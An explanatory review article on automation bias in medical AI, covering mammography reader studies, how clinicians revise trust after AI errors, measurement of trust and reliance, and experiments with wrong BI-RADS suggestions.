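# Automation bias and how clinicians revise their trust after AI failures

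## Automation bias and the ways a medical AI can be wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own checking or over contrary evidence. Psychologists first described it in pilots, and medical researchers took an interest once software began to mark X-ray images, check prescriptions and propose treatments. The subject also includes how clinicians decide how much to keep relying on software after they find out that it misled them.

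In a British breast screening study in the early 2000s, for example, film readers looked at four X-ray films of a woman's breasts, then at a paper printout on which a program had placed marks, known as prompts, wherever it detected something suspicious. They then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers a set of 60 cases, including nine in which the woman had cancer but the printout was blank. The readers chose recall in 21% of their readings of those nine cases. Another 19 readers, who saw the same films without the software's help, chose it in 46%.

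The size of that gap is uncertain. The researchers added the unaided group only after the first results surprised them, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. After six senior readers reviewed the films again, the researchers also concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

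An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out, such as a cancer the software left unmarked. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated suggestion, such as recalling a healthy woman because a prompt sits on harmless tissue. Some commission errors lead directly to treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%.

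Definitions of automation bias differ slightly. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in their systematic review *Automation bias*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, reserve the term for situations where people make more errors with the machine than they would without it. The chapter's definition requires a comparison with unaided work. That comparison is important because more than half of the unaided readings in the British experiment also missed the unmarked cancers, and the software could not have caused those misses.

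### Trust, reliance and what readers notice

Trust here means a clinician's willingness to depend on a system when its advice might be wrong. Reliance means what the clinician does with the advice, regardless of how much trust they report. Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust explicitly, 41 of them through self-report.

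Asking people whether they trust a tool is of some use, because those who say they do tend to use it more, according to research that Alberdi and colleagues summarise in their chapter. But people can rely on a tool more than their answers suggest. For example, a mammogram reader might complain that the prompts are a nuisance, rate her trust at two out of ten, and ignore most of the marks, as she says she does. Yet when a film has no marks, she feels reassured and moves on a little sooner. She depends on the software a good deal when reading these unmarked films, and a questionnaire that records only her distrust would miss this.

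The reader is invented, but researchers have observed the habit. The chapter describes readers who took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall, and quotes one who said of a doubtful film that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". The software's makers intended it only to direct attention, and they warned users in its labelling not to drop a finding because the device had failed to mark it. Alberdi and colleagues point out that such a warning helps only readers who know they are doing this. They also conjecture that a subtler effect may occur, in which a reader who expects prompts settles on "no recall" for a borderline film and relies on a prompt to make her reconsider. That reader never changes a decision to recall because a prompt is missing, and could truthfully say so.

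Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often the system is right on the kind of case at hand. For this software, it would have meant giving little weight to a mark and more weight to a blank printout. Earlier evaluations had found that the program marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of about two marks on every case, most of them false. A reader who concluded from experience that unmarked films were usually normal was therefore right. The experimenters then raised the share of cancers the software missed, without telling the readers. All 20 readers who used the software had previously worked through test sets in which it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set, it missed 20 out of 30.

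Only ten participants filled in the final questionnaire, so there is little evidence on whether they noticed that the software was doing worse. Four of the ten thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the prompts more useful than in the earlier sets because fewer of them were distracting, even though the software did worst in this session. What clinicians say about a system, whether they follow it and whether they ever learn that it was wrong have to be measured separately.

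### How a system can be wrong

A false positive is a report of disease where there is none, and a false negative is a failure to report disease that is there. Marking software can produce a false negative by leaving the image blank or by marking only the wrong places. In the British experiment, aided readers detected a smaller share of cancers than unaided readers did, by 25 percentage points when the software left the image blank and by 13 points when it marked only the wrong places.

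Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or system calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it calls negative. Suppose a radiologist with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%, which is close to American practice, reads 10,000 screening mammograms, 50 of them from women with breast cancer. She recalls about 43 of the women with cancer and misses seven. She also recalls 796 of the 9,950 healthy women and clears the other 9,154. Only about one in twenty of the 839 women recalled for tests has cancer, even though the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity both look high.

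Averages can also hide where the errors fall. A system with an overall sensitivity of 90% might catch 95% of cases in four-fifths of patients and 70% in the remaining fifth. This error is systematic, and a clinician who relies on the overall figure will trust the system too much for patients in the smaller group. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a large study in which chest X-ray models systematically underdiagnosed disease in female and Black patients.

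An out-of-distribution case is of a kind that was absent or rare in the system's training data. A cautious system would flag such a case as unfamiliar, but many do not. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the danger that a usually reliable program will confidently rate the risk of cancer as low on an unfamiliar image, and that a busy clinician will then stop considering alternatives. The program's good record on ordinary cases makes the error harder to catch.

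Any of the kinds of error above can be severe or trivial. An error is severe if it would probably cause serious harm if the clinician acted on it. In breast screening, a missed cancer is generally worse than a false alarm, though false alarms lead to biopsies and distress. A count of errors that ignores severity gives a harmless stray mark the same weight as a missed tumour.

### How a reader study works

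Much of the evidence on automation bias in radiology comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images, usually with and without AI. The trial that preceded the British experiment followed this standard design. Taylor and colleagues, working with University College London, gave 50 readers 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Each reader read every case once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. This gap, called a washout period, is meant to let readers forget the films. Comparing each reader's results with and without prompts largely cancels out differences in skill between readers. The researchers knew the right answers from biopsies or from a clear result at the next screening round.

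A third of those cases were cancers. In a real screening programme the figure is below 1%, as *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* notes. Researchers enrich the mix because they have to. If 50 mammograms in 10,000 show cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist meets a missed cancer about once in every 2,000 films, and no experiment can wait that long. (The same arithmetic suggests why a radiologist in practice gets few chances to learn what the software tends to miss.)

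Researchers can also control the AI's mistakes directly. Zheng and colleagues, whose work the handbook chapter describes, showed seven radiologists the same kind of images under five conditions, one without prompts and four with prompts whose accuracy the team varied. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the areas without a prompt. Some teams go further and use sham AI, in which researchers write the suggestions themselves and present them to readers as an AI system's output. One group in Cologne did this with mammograms. Sham AI lets researchers decide which cases the "AI" gets wrong and how badly, but the invented errors may not resemble those a real product makes.

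These test conditions push error rates above those in practice. The machine fails far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the cases are hard. Even the unaided readers in the British experiment caught only 68% of the cancers, whereas sensitivity in practice is usually around 80%. People also behave differently in a test. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* explains that readers who know they are being tested tend to call more films suspicious, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study that found only a weak correlation between mammographers' accuracy in a test and their accuracy in the clinic.

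The comparison between aided and unaided reading is more reliable, because both groups face the same unusual mix of cases. Its result is best read as an estimate of how much worse readers do when the software is wrong. To estimate harm in practice, that effect has to be multiplied by how often the software is wrong. If software misses 10% of cancers, and readers catch 12 to 21 percentage points fewer of those (the range in the British experiment after excluding the invisible cancers), readers would miss one or two more cancers in every hundred. This assumes the laboratory effect carries over to practice, and it leaves out whatever readers gain from correct prompts.

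A loss that small can be missed in an average. Taylor's trial found no significant effect of the software on sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed 5,839 of the trial's reading reports, spot by spot, and found significant effects in opposite directions. Readers were more likely to examine a cancer that the software had marked and to call it malignant, but less likely to detect or suspect one that it had not marked. The reports also showed that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a spot that was not the cancer. The usual scoring counts these as successes because it considers only whether a woman was recalled.

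### From the cockpit to the mammogram

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Researchers were writing about complacency among users of automated systems in the early 1980s. Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in 1998, in a study of pilots in a simulated flight, and divided the pilots' mistakes into omissions and commissions. Skitka and colleagues then repeated the finding with students. Many students followed the automated aid when the other instruments contradicted it, even though they had been told that the aid was imperfect and the other instruments were completely reliable. A radiologist reading a mammogram is in a harder position, because there is no completely reliable second instrument to check.

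Medicine first encountered the problem on a large scale with computer-aided detection, the prompting software used in the British experiment. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms were read with it. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised what it paid for readings with the software, and by 2008 the software was used on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report these figures in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* and put the cost at over $400 million a year.

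Some early studies had reported that radiologists found more cancers with the software, but the British results and a 2006 study by Taplin and colleagues gave reason for caution. In the 2006 study, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without prompts. The prompts helped them with visible cancers that the software marked but made them worse at detecting visible cancers that it did not mark.

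Joshua Fenton and colleagues later studied routine practice, examining 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection software during that period. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reported that with the software, 32% more women returned for tests and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear gain in early detection. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

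The study by Fenton's team covered the software's first years, when radiologists were still getting used to it. Lehman and colleagues looked at 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and found almost no difference in accuracy with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. The extra false alarms that Fenton's team saw did not reappear. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, sensitivity was lower with it, at 83.3% against 89.6%. That would fit the omission errors seen in the laboratory, but it is a subgroup result from an observational study, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution.

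Neural networks, which learn from past images, have since replaced this software and perform much better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

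Better software does not by itself remove automation bias. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes the same over-reliance in research on mammogram aids, with more misses and more false alarms when the aid fails. An accurate system can still produce good trial results because readers have fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but they also get less practice at spotting them.

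## What renegotiating trust after a failure means

When a clinician finds out that a generally accurate system was wrong about one of her patients, she has to decide whether to keep using it as before. Her department may have to make the same decision for everyone who uses the system. Trust renegotiation means revising, after experiencing a failure, when and how far to rely on a system.

Neither "renegotiating trust after a failure" nor "trust" itself has a settled definition in the literature. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies and found that 15 defined trust, each differently. The review's main themes are users' understanding of AI, their background and experience, and how useful they find AI. Repairing trust after an error appears only among the additional considerations.

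"Renegotiation" is also partly a metaphor, because software cannot bargain. Either a clinician changes their own rules about what to check, or a department, its managers and the company that sells the tool change their agreement. Several better-studied ideas each cover part of this process.

### The ideas it draws on

Renegotiating trust after a failure aims at trust calibration, which means matching trust to what the system can do. Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Clinical AI*, add that what a system can do changes during use. They borrow the term "calibration point" for a moment when performance gets better or worse and trust should change with it. A failure may mark such a moment, or it may be one of the errors expected from a system that is right 95% of the time. Trust calibration does not include a method for telling the two apart.

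Trust repair means restoring trust after something has damaged it, for instance by having the system apologise. Its counterpart, trust dampening, means lowering a user's expectations where they are too high. BoneXpert, a product that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray, does something similar by automatically rejecting images it cannot assess. In a survey that Browne and colleagues cite, 48% of radiologists called this important for building their trust. Browne and colleagues leave open whether repair and dampening work as intended in clinics. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations, notes that earlier research on such services focused on building trust and included little on repairing it.

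Repairing trust also assumes that the old level was right. If a program fails because it reads images from the hospital's new scanner badly, an apology that restores the radiologists' trust will do harm.

Algorithm aversion is one bad outcome of renegotiating trust. Browne and colleagues use the term broadly, for too little trust leading to too little use. The narrower meaning, from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), is abandoning a system after seeing it err, even though it still outperforms the alternative. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake a reward on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, errors included, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Under the narrower definition, a radiologist who drops a program that misses more cancers than she does is not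 showing algorithm aversion, so a researcher has to know how well the clinician does alone before applying the label.

These three ideas mostly concern one person and one machine. Browne and colleagues argue that trust forms over a longer period, in five stages: before development, during development, while developers gather evidence, during use, and after deployment, when somebody has to keep monitoring the tool. A clinician may trust a system because a respected senior colleague does, before seeing any of its predictions. As an example of a department revising the terms of its trust, they describe Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers met emergency department leaders every month. After a month of use, they took feedback to a governance committee, which changed the workflow.

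*Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026) comes closest to describing how clinicians experience renegotiating trust. Based on 29 interviews with clinicians in various roles, the study identifies five recurring ways of working with AI: withdrawn, concealed, selective, cautious and routine. Clinicians move between them as risk, responsibility and the clinical situation change, so a doctor who has adopted a tool may still set it aside for a particular patient. However, the interviews cover adjustment for any reason, not specifically after failures, and what clinicians report may differ from what they do.

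Renegotiation, then, has the same aim as calibration and, like trust repair, starts from a failure. An individual or a department can come to trust the AI more, trust it less, or trust it more in some kinds of case and less in others. The change counts as renegotiation whether or not it is an improvement.

### How people react to a machine's errors

Most of the basic findings come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and the participants were usually not clinicians. In an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in it. Their trust dropped when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually over later trials.

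The kind of error matters too. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. The aid failed on easy targets for some participants and only on difficult ones for others. Those who saw it fail on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult targets, and they performed worse overall.

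An error that looks absurd to a radiologist reduces trust in the program, even though it can be weak evidence about how the program handles subtle cases. This reaction makes sense if one thinks of the aid as a colleague, because a junior doctor who overlooks an obvious fracture will probably overlook a subtle one. But the images that are hard for a neural network may not be the ones that are hard for people.

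Explaining why a tool makes mistakes can change how people react to them. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who learned why it might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A vendor who explains a failure convincingly may therefore restore a hospital's reliance on a tool without improving the tool.

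### A worked illustration

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a clinician believes that a system is right 95% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get 95 cases right and five wrong. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(95, 5), where the first number counts successes and the second counts failures. The expected accuracy is the first number divided by the sum of the two. One new error raises the second number to six, so her estimate falls only slightly, from 95% to 95/101, or about 94%.

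Now suppose the error occurred in a patient with a metal implant, and she has almost no experience of the system on such patients. She had assumed it would do as well on them as on anyone else, but this belief has the weight of only two cases, Beta(1.9, 0.1). The same error lowers her estimate for these patients to 1.9/3, or about 63%. The two calculations differ only in whether she counts the error as evidence about patients in general or about patients with implants. Explaining why the system failed matters because it helps her decide which estimate to revise.

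Whether she should change her behaviour depends also on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of advice is right, *B* the gain from accepting right advice without checking it, and *H* the harm from accepting wrong advice. Accepting unchecked is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

If wrong advice does nine times as much harm as right advice does good, the threshold is 0.90. If it does 99 times as much, the threshold is 0.99.

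| Kind of case | Estimate before the error | Estimate after it | Threshold 0.90 (*H* = 9*B*) | Threshold 0.99 (*H* = 99*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 95% | 94% | Accept unchecked, before and after | Check, before and after |
| Patients with implants | 95% | 63% | Accept before, check after | Check, before and after |

In the right-hand column, the clinician should have been checking all along. She can learn this from an error that shows how much harm the system's mistakes do, even if she learns little about how often they occur. Suppose she thought of wrong answers as a nuisance until one nearly killed a patient. Her threshold would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, while her estimate of the system's accuracy would barely change. To an observer, she might seem to be overreacting to a single case.

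Recovery is slow in this model. The system has to be right 19 times in a row to bring either estimate back to 95%, because 95% accuracy means 19 successes for every error. It is therefore not irrational in itself for a trust rating to drop after one error and climb back over many correct answers. Seeing 19 ordinary patients may take a morning, but if one patient in 200 has an implant, it takes about 3,800 patients to reach 19 with implants. She would need about 500 correct answers in a row to raise her estimate for ordinary patients from 94% to the stricter threshold of 99%.

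The model assumes she learns whether each answer was right. In practice, she may hear only about the failures that harmed someone, and not about the other failures or the many successes. The model also treats each kind of case separately, although a failure on implants might reasonably make her slightly more doubtful about other unusual images. Finally, *p* has to be the accuracy of the advice in front of her. For the mammography software described earlier, a single overall accuracy figure would mislead her both when the printout has marks and when it is blank.

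### Five possible outcomes

The illustration suggests five outcomes, depending on where the error lands and what checking costs.

After a failure, a clinician may keep relying on the AI as much as before. This is reasonable if her belief about its reliability was firm, the error was of a kind she expected, and her estimate of its reliability is still above the threshold for accepting its advice. It also happens when she never finds out about the error. The two situations look identical in a log of how often she accepts advice.

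Clinicians may come to trust the system only for some kinds of case, as with the implants. This keeps most of the system's benefit, but it works only if they can recognise beforehand the cases where the system is likely to fail. An implant is visible on an X-ray, but if the system fails on patients with a particular genetic variant that nobody has tested for, clinicians can't tell which patients those are.

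A clinician may respond to a failure by checking the tool's advice more often. She should not accept advice unchecked when its accuracy falls below the threshold, but advice that is right 63% of the time may still draw her attention to something she had overlooked. The extra checking takes time and cancels some of the workload savings for which the hospital bought the tool.

She may instead reject everything the system produces. That is hard to justify for the clinician whose belief rests on 100 cases. For someone in her first week with the tool, the belief might carry the weight of only two cases, and one error would then lower her estimate to 63% for every patient. Early failures can do lasting damage because a clinician who stops looking at the output also stops collecting the evidence that might change her mind. If the system is better than the alternative, her rejection is algorithm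 aversion.

Finally, the department may withdraw the tool. That makes sense if checking every output takes longer than working without it, or if the failures are severe and nobody can predict which cases will cause them. Unlike one doctor's decision to stop using the tool, withdrawal also takes it away from colleagues who were using it well.

Judging by their names, four of the orientations in *Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* roughly match these outcomes. Routine use resembles no change, selective use resembles restriction, cautious use resembles more checking, and withdrawn use resembles rejection. Concealed use matches none of them, but it matters to a department because the department cannot revise the terms of AI use it does not know about.

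### Putting the terms in writing

A department could also decide in advance what would count as a failure and how it would respond. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes treating trust as a set of testable promises, each with conditions that count as a breach. This contract is a professional agreement and does not settle legal liability.

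The first promise, reliability, requires the system's stated confidence to match how often it is right. If it reports 90% confidence on 100 cases and is right on 75, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The second promise, scope and equity, requires the developer to state which patients the system is for and to show that it works across the relevant groups among them. The third promise covers shift and uncertainty. The system should become less confident or pass the case to a human when the data are unfamiliar.

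The developer produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. A breach occurs when results differ materially from those the hospital accepted at deployment. Possible responses include retraining the system, investigating the cause and suspending use. If the system fails in one group of patients, the hospital can also put restricted trust in writing by changing its documentation to exclude that group.

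The proposal makes departments less dependent on what individual doctors happen to notice. But it comes from a viewpoint article, which offers no evidence that hospitals using such contracts respond better to failures. Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold and that some groups may be too small to analyse. In a group of 20 patients a year, one extra error changes the measured accuracy by five percentage points, so a hospital would struggle to distinguish a breach from bad luck. The listed triggers for a new check also omit a clinician's report of a severe error, which a hospital adopting the scheme would probably want to add.

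### How researchers have measured trust

To find out which outcome follows a failure, researchers would have to measure trust and reliance before and after it. The review by Strong and colleagues shows that they seldom have the right data. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, some used more than one method, but most relied on self-report. Only 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and six compared trust with whether the AI was right. Strong and colleagues conclude that this literature cannot show how far stated trust and observed reliance diverge, or in which direction. They recommend using all three kinds of measurement together, under varying error rates and time pressure.

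The review also states that studies have documented "trust collapse", but neither of the two studies it cites shows this. The term describes a significant decline in trust after clinicians saw errors, even though the system was performing within expected bounds. Such a decline would be good evidence of algorithm aversion in medicine.

The first is an online experiment by Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. In it, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked at X-rays of arms and hands and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw the AI's saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced its output, and later its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. They rated their trust in AI from 0 to 5 at the start, after each examination and at the end. By the end, average trust had fallen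 from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers.

A fall of 0.7 points on that scale is a moderate decline, and the AI's performance justified it. Rainey and colleagues deliberately used a system that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on images from a hospital. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, and it gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence. Participants who initially rated their trust at about 4 out of 5 were arguably moving towards calibrated trust.

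It is also unclear what the participants were reacting to. Nobody told them the correct diagnoses, so they could only notice that the AI disagreed with them or that its map highlighted an odd place. Their own readings were a poor guide, since they were right only about half the time without AI. Each participant received three examinations at random, so roughly one in six would have seen no AI errors. Sixteen of the 94 gave no final rating, and the researchers did not test the change in trust scores statistically.

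The other study is Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care doctors received treatment advice from a sham AI. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. These figures describe reliance on individual recommendations, and the article reports no measure of trust before and after a bad one. Every doctor saw both kinds of advice, so the researchers could in principle have checked whether doctors rejected more safe advice after seeing unsafe advice, but the article does not report that comparison.

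The two studies therefore do not show whether clinicians' trust collapses after errors they should have expected. To answer that question, a study must measure trust repeatedly, and its participants must learn when the AI was wrong. An experiment in which pharmacists rated their trust after every AI answer comes closer to meeting these requirements.

### The objection to measuring trust and reliance

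Some researchers think the field measures the wrong things. In their position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) call the usual measures a TRAP, an acronym for trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task. They argue that using any of these measures assumes that the AI's task is the same as the clinician's own decision and that she either accepts or rejects its output.

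Real use is often messier. A doctor may follow part of a recommendation and leave the rest, as intensive care clinicians do with treatment advice. An experiment may show her the AI's answer while she is deciding, but the hospital's version appears after she has placed her order, too late to help. She may also use the AI in ways its designers never planned, such as showing its explanation to a patient. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis need not harm anyone if the diagnosis also prompts her to order a test that reveals the truth.

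The severity of an error depends on what happens to the patient. An experiment that stops at the diagnosis can therefore overstate the danger, or understate it if the wrong answer leads the clinician to cancel a test she would otherwise have ordered.

Still, the objection does not justify dropping the measures. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves say that researchers should not abandon them entirely, and that calibrating trust is essential where error-prone systems perform critical tasks. When software and a radiologist both judge whether the same scan shows cancer, they are doing nearly the same job, and whether she follows a wrong answer affects her patient's safety. The objection is stronger for treatment advice, which has many parts and often no single right answer.

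Researchers can also measure reliance by degree. Festor and colleagues also measured how far each doctor moved towards the AI's dose by dividing the change in the doctor's dose by the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's. A doctor who planned 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would score 0.5. Researchers could also record the tests and follow-up visits that a clinician orders. A radiologist might agree with the software's wrong "no cancer" result but book another scan in six weeks because something about the image bothers her. Recording only her agreement would overstate her reliance on the software.

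## Wrong cancer ratings shown to mammography readers

The mammography software of the early 2000s only placed marks on an image. Newer systems can also rate how suspicious an examination looks, on the same scale radiologists use in their reports. Because radiologists can copy these ratings, researchers can study reliance directly by changing some of the ratings and counting how often readers follow them. Teams in Cologne and Milan have each run such an experiment.

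### What a rating means for the patient

The scale is the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology publishes. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that a BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. Five of the categories are relevant here.

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
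|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to report | Practically none | Routine screening |
| 2 | Harmless finding | Practically none | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | New images in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Between 2% and 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

An error of one category can be trivial or severe, depending on the categories involved. If a radiologist rates a harmless cyst as 1 instead of 2, nothing changes for the patient. But if she accepts a suggestion of 3 for a cluster of calcium specks she would have rated 4, the patient goes home for six months, and any cancer there has that much longer to grow. The opposite error, from 3 to 4, sends a woman for a biopsy when her chance of cancer is at most 2%. Confusing 4 with 5 matters less, since both lead to a biopsy.

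The Cologne team counted errors by exact category, so its figures can include mistakes that would make no difference to a patient. Some researchers merge categories to avoid this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) treats categories 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as intermediate, and 4 and 5 as malignant.

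### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms and a sham AI that suggested a BI-RADS category for each. According to Sánchez, the readers believed the suggestions came from a newly developed product. Eleven readers were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced, and five were very experienced, with more than 15 years on average.

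The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong, so a reader who judged the system by the first ten would have overestimated its accuracy. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' worry that radiologists who have come to trust an AI may "stop critically engaging with the AI results".

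| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These percentages mean that a typical inexperienced reader correctly rated two or three of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions, and a very experienced reader five or six.

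The readers must have overruled the AI in about a fifth of the cases where its suggestion was right, because they rated those cases wrongly. A wrong rating after a wrong suggestion also doesn't prove that the reader copied it. If the right category was 2, the AI suggested 4 and the reader chose 3, she was wrong without agreeing with the AI, though its suggestion may well have raised her rating.

Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, following such suggestions would mean commission errors, such as unnecessary biopsies. Inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, and the researchers, quoted in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, suggested that this may have made them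 easier to mislead. That is plausible, but inexperience brings both low confidence and poor accuracy, and comparing experience groups cannot separate their effects.

### The missing unaided reading

RSNA's press release says the radiologists' accuracy fell when the suggestion was wrong. The fall is measured from their accuracy with correct suggestions, not from their normal accuracy without AI. They rated all 50 mammograms with the sham AI's help, and neither the abstract nor the press release mentions any reading without it.

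Without an unaided baseline, the experiment can't show how much of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers came from wrong suggestions, right suggestions, or the difficulty of the cases. Suppose these readers would have rated 60% of all the cases correctly on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by about 40 points, and right suggestions would have raised it by about 20. But if the 12 cases with wrong suggestions happened to be hard, and the readers would have rated only 35% of them correctly unaided, wrong suggestions would have lowered accuracy by only about 15 points, and much of the gap would come from the difficulty of the cases. (The 60% and 35% are invented for illustration.) The experiment also can't show whether the readers would have done better overall without the AI, because that depends on how much the right suggestions helped them.

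Still, this should not be taken to explain the whole gap. A random choice among the five categories would be right 20% of the time, and the inexperienced radiologists did no better than that on the 12 cases. Radiologists working alone would surely beat chance unless the cases were extraordinarily hard. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead readers, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. The difference between experience groups is also hard to interpret, because very experienced readers may have resisted the AI better or may simply have been better at those 12 cases.

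*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, cites the result as showing that even the most experienced readers are prone to automation bias. The study has no baseline, but the claim still holds if one accepts that experts with over 15 years' practice would normally rate more than 45.5% of such cases correctly. Under the stricter definition in Alberdi and colleagues' chapter, which requires more errors with the machine than without it, the claim remains an inference.

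Another experiment used a commercial AI system and the errors it actually made. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read a set of mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. Half the women had cancer. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With 379 women in each group, that meant 23 more missed cancers and 71 fewer false alarms. The AI made readers more reluctant to call a mammogram suspicious, which helped healthy women and harmed some women with cancer. Finding this trade-off required the baseline reading without AI, because comparing right with wrong suggestions could not have shown it.

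### Seeing the AI's rating before or after one's own

In the Milan experiment, reported in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) asked six breast radiologists to read the same 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three sessions between March and June 2024. The radiologists read unaided in the first session, with an AI's ratings in the second, and with ratings plus saliency maps in the third. The sessions were at least a month apart.

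The researchers used a real AI but shifted 30% of its ratings up or down by one category without telling the readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the shift as large enough to be plausible and too small to be obviously wrong. In each session with AI, six readers rated 60 altered examinations, producing 360 readings. In half of these, the reader saw the AI's rating before forming her own. In the other half, she rated the mammogram first and could change her rating after seeing the AI's.

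When readers saw the AI's altered rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it second, they changed a correct first rating towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The researchers call the first effect automation bias and the second anchoring-related revision bias.

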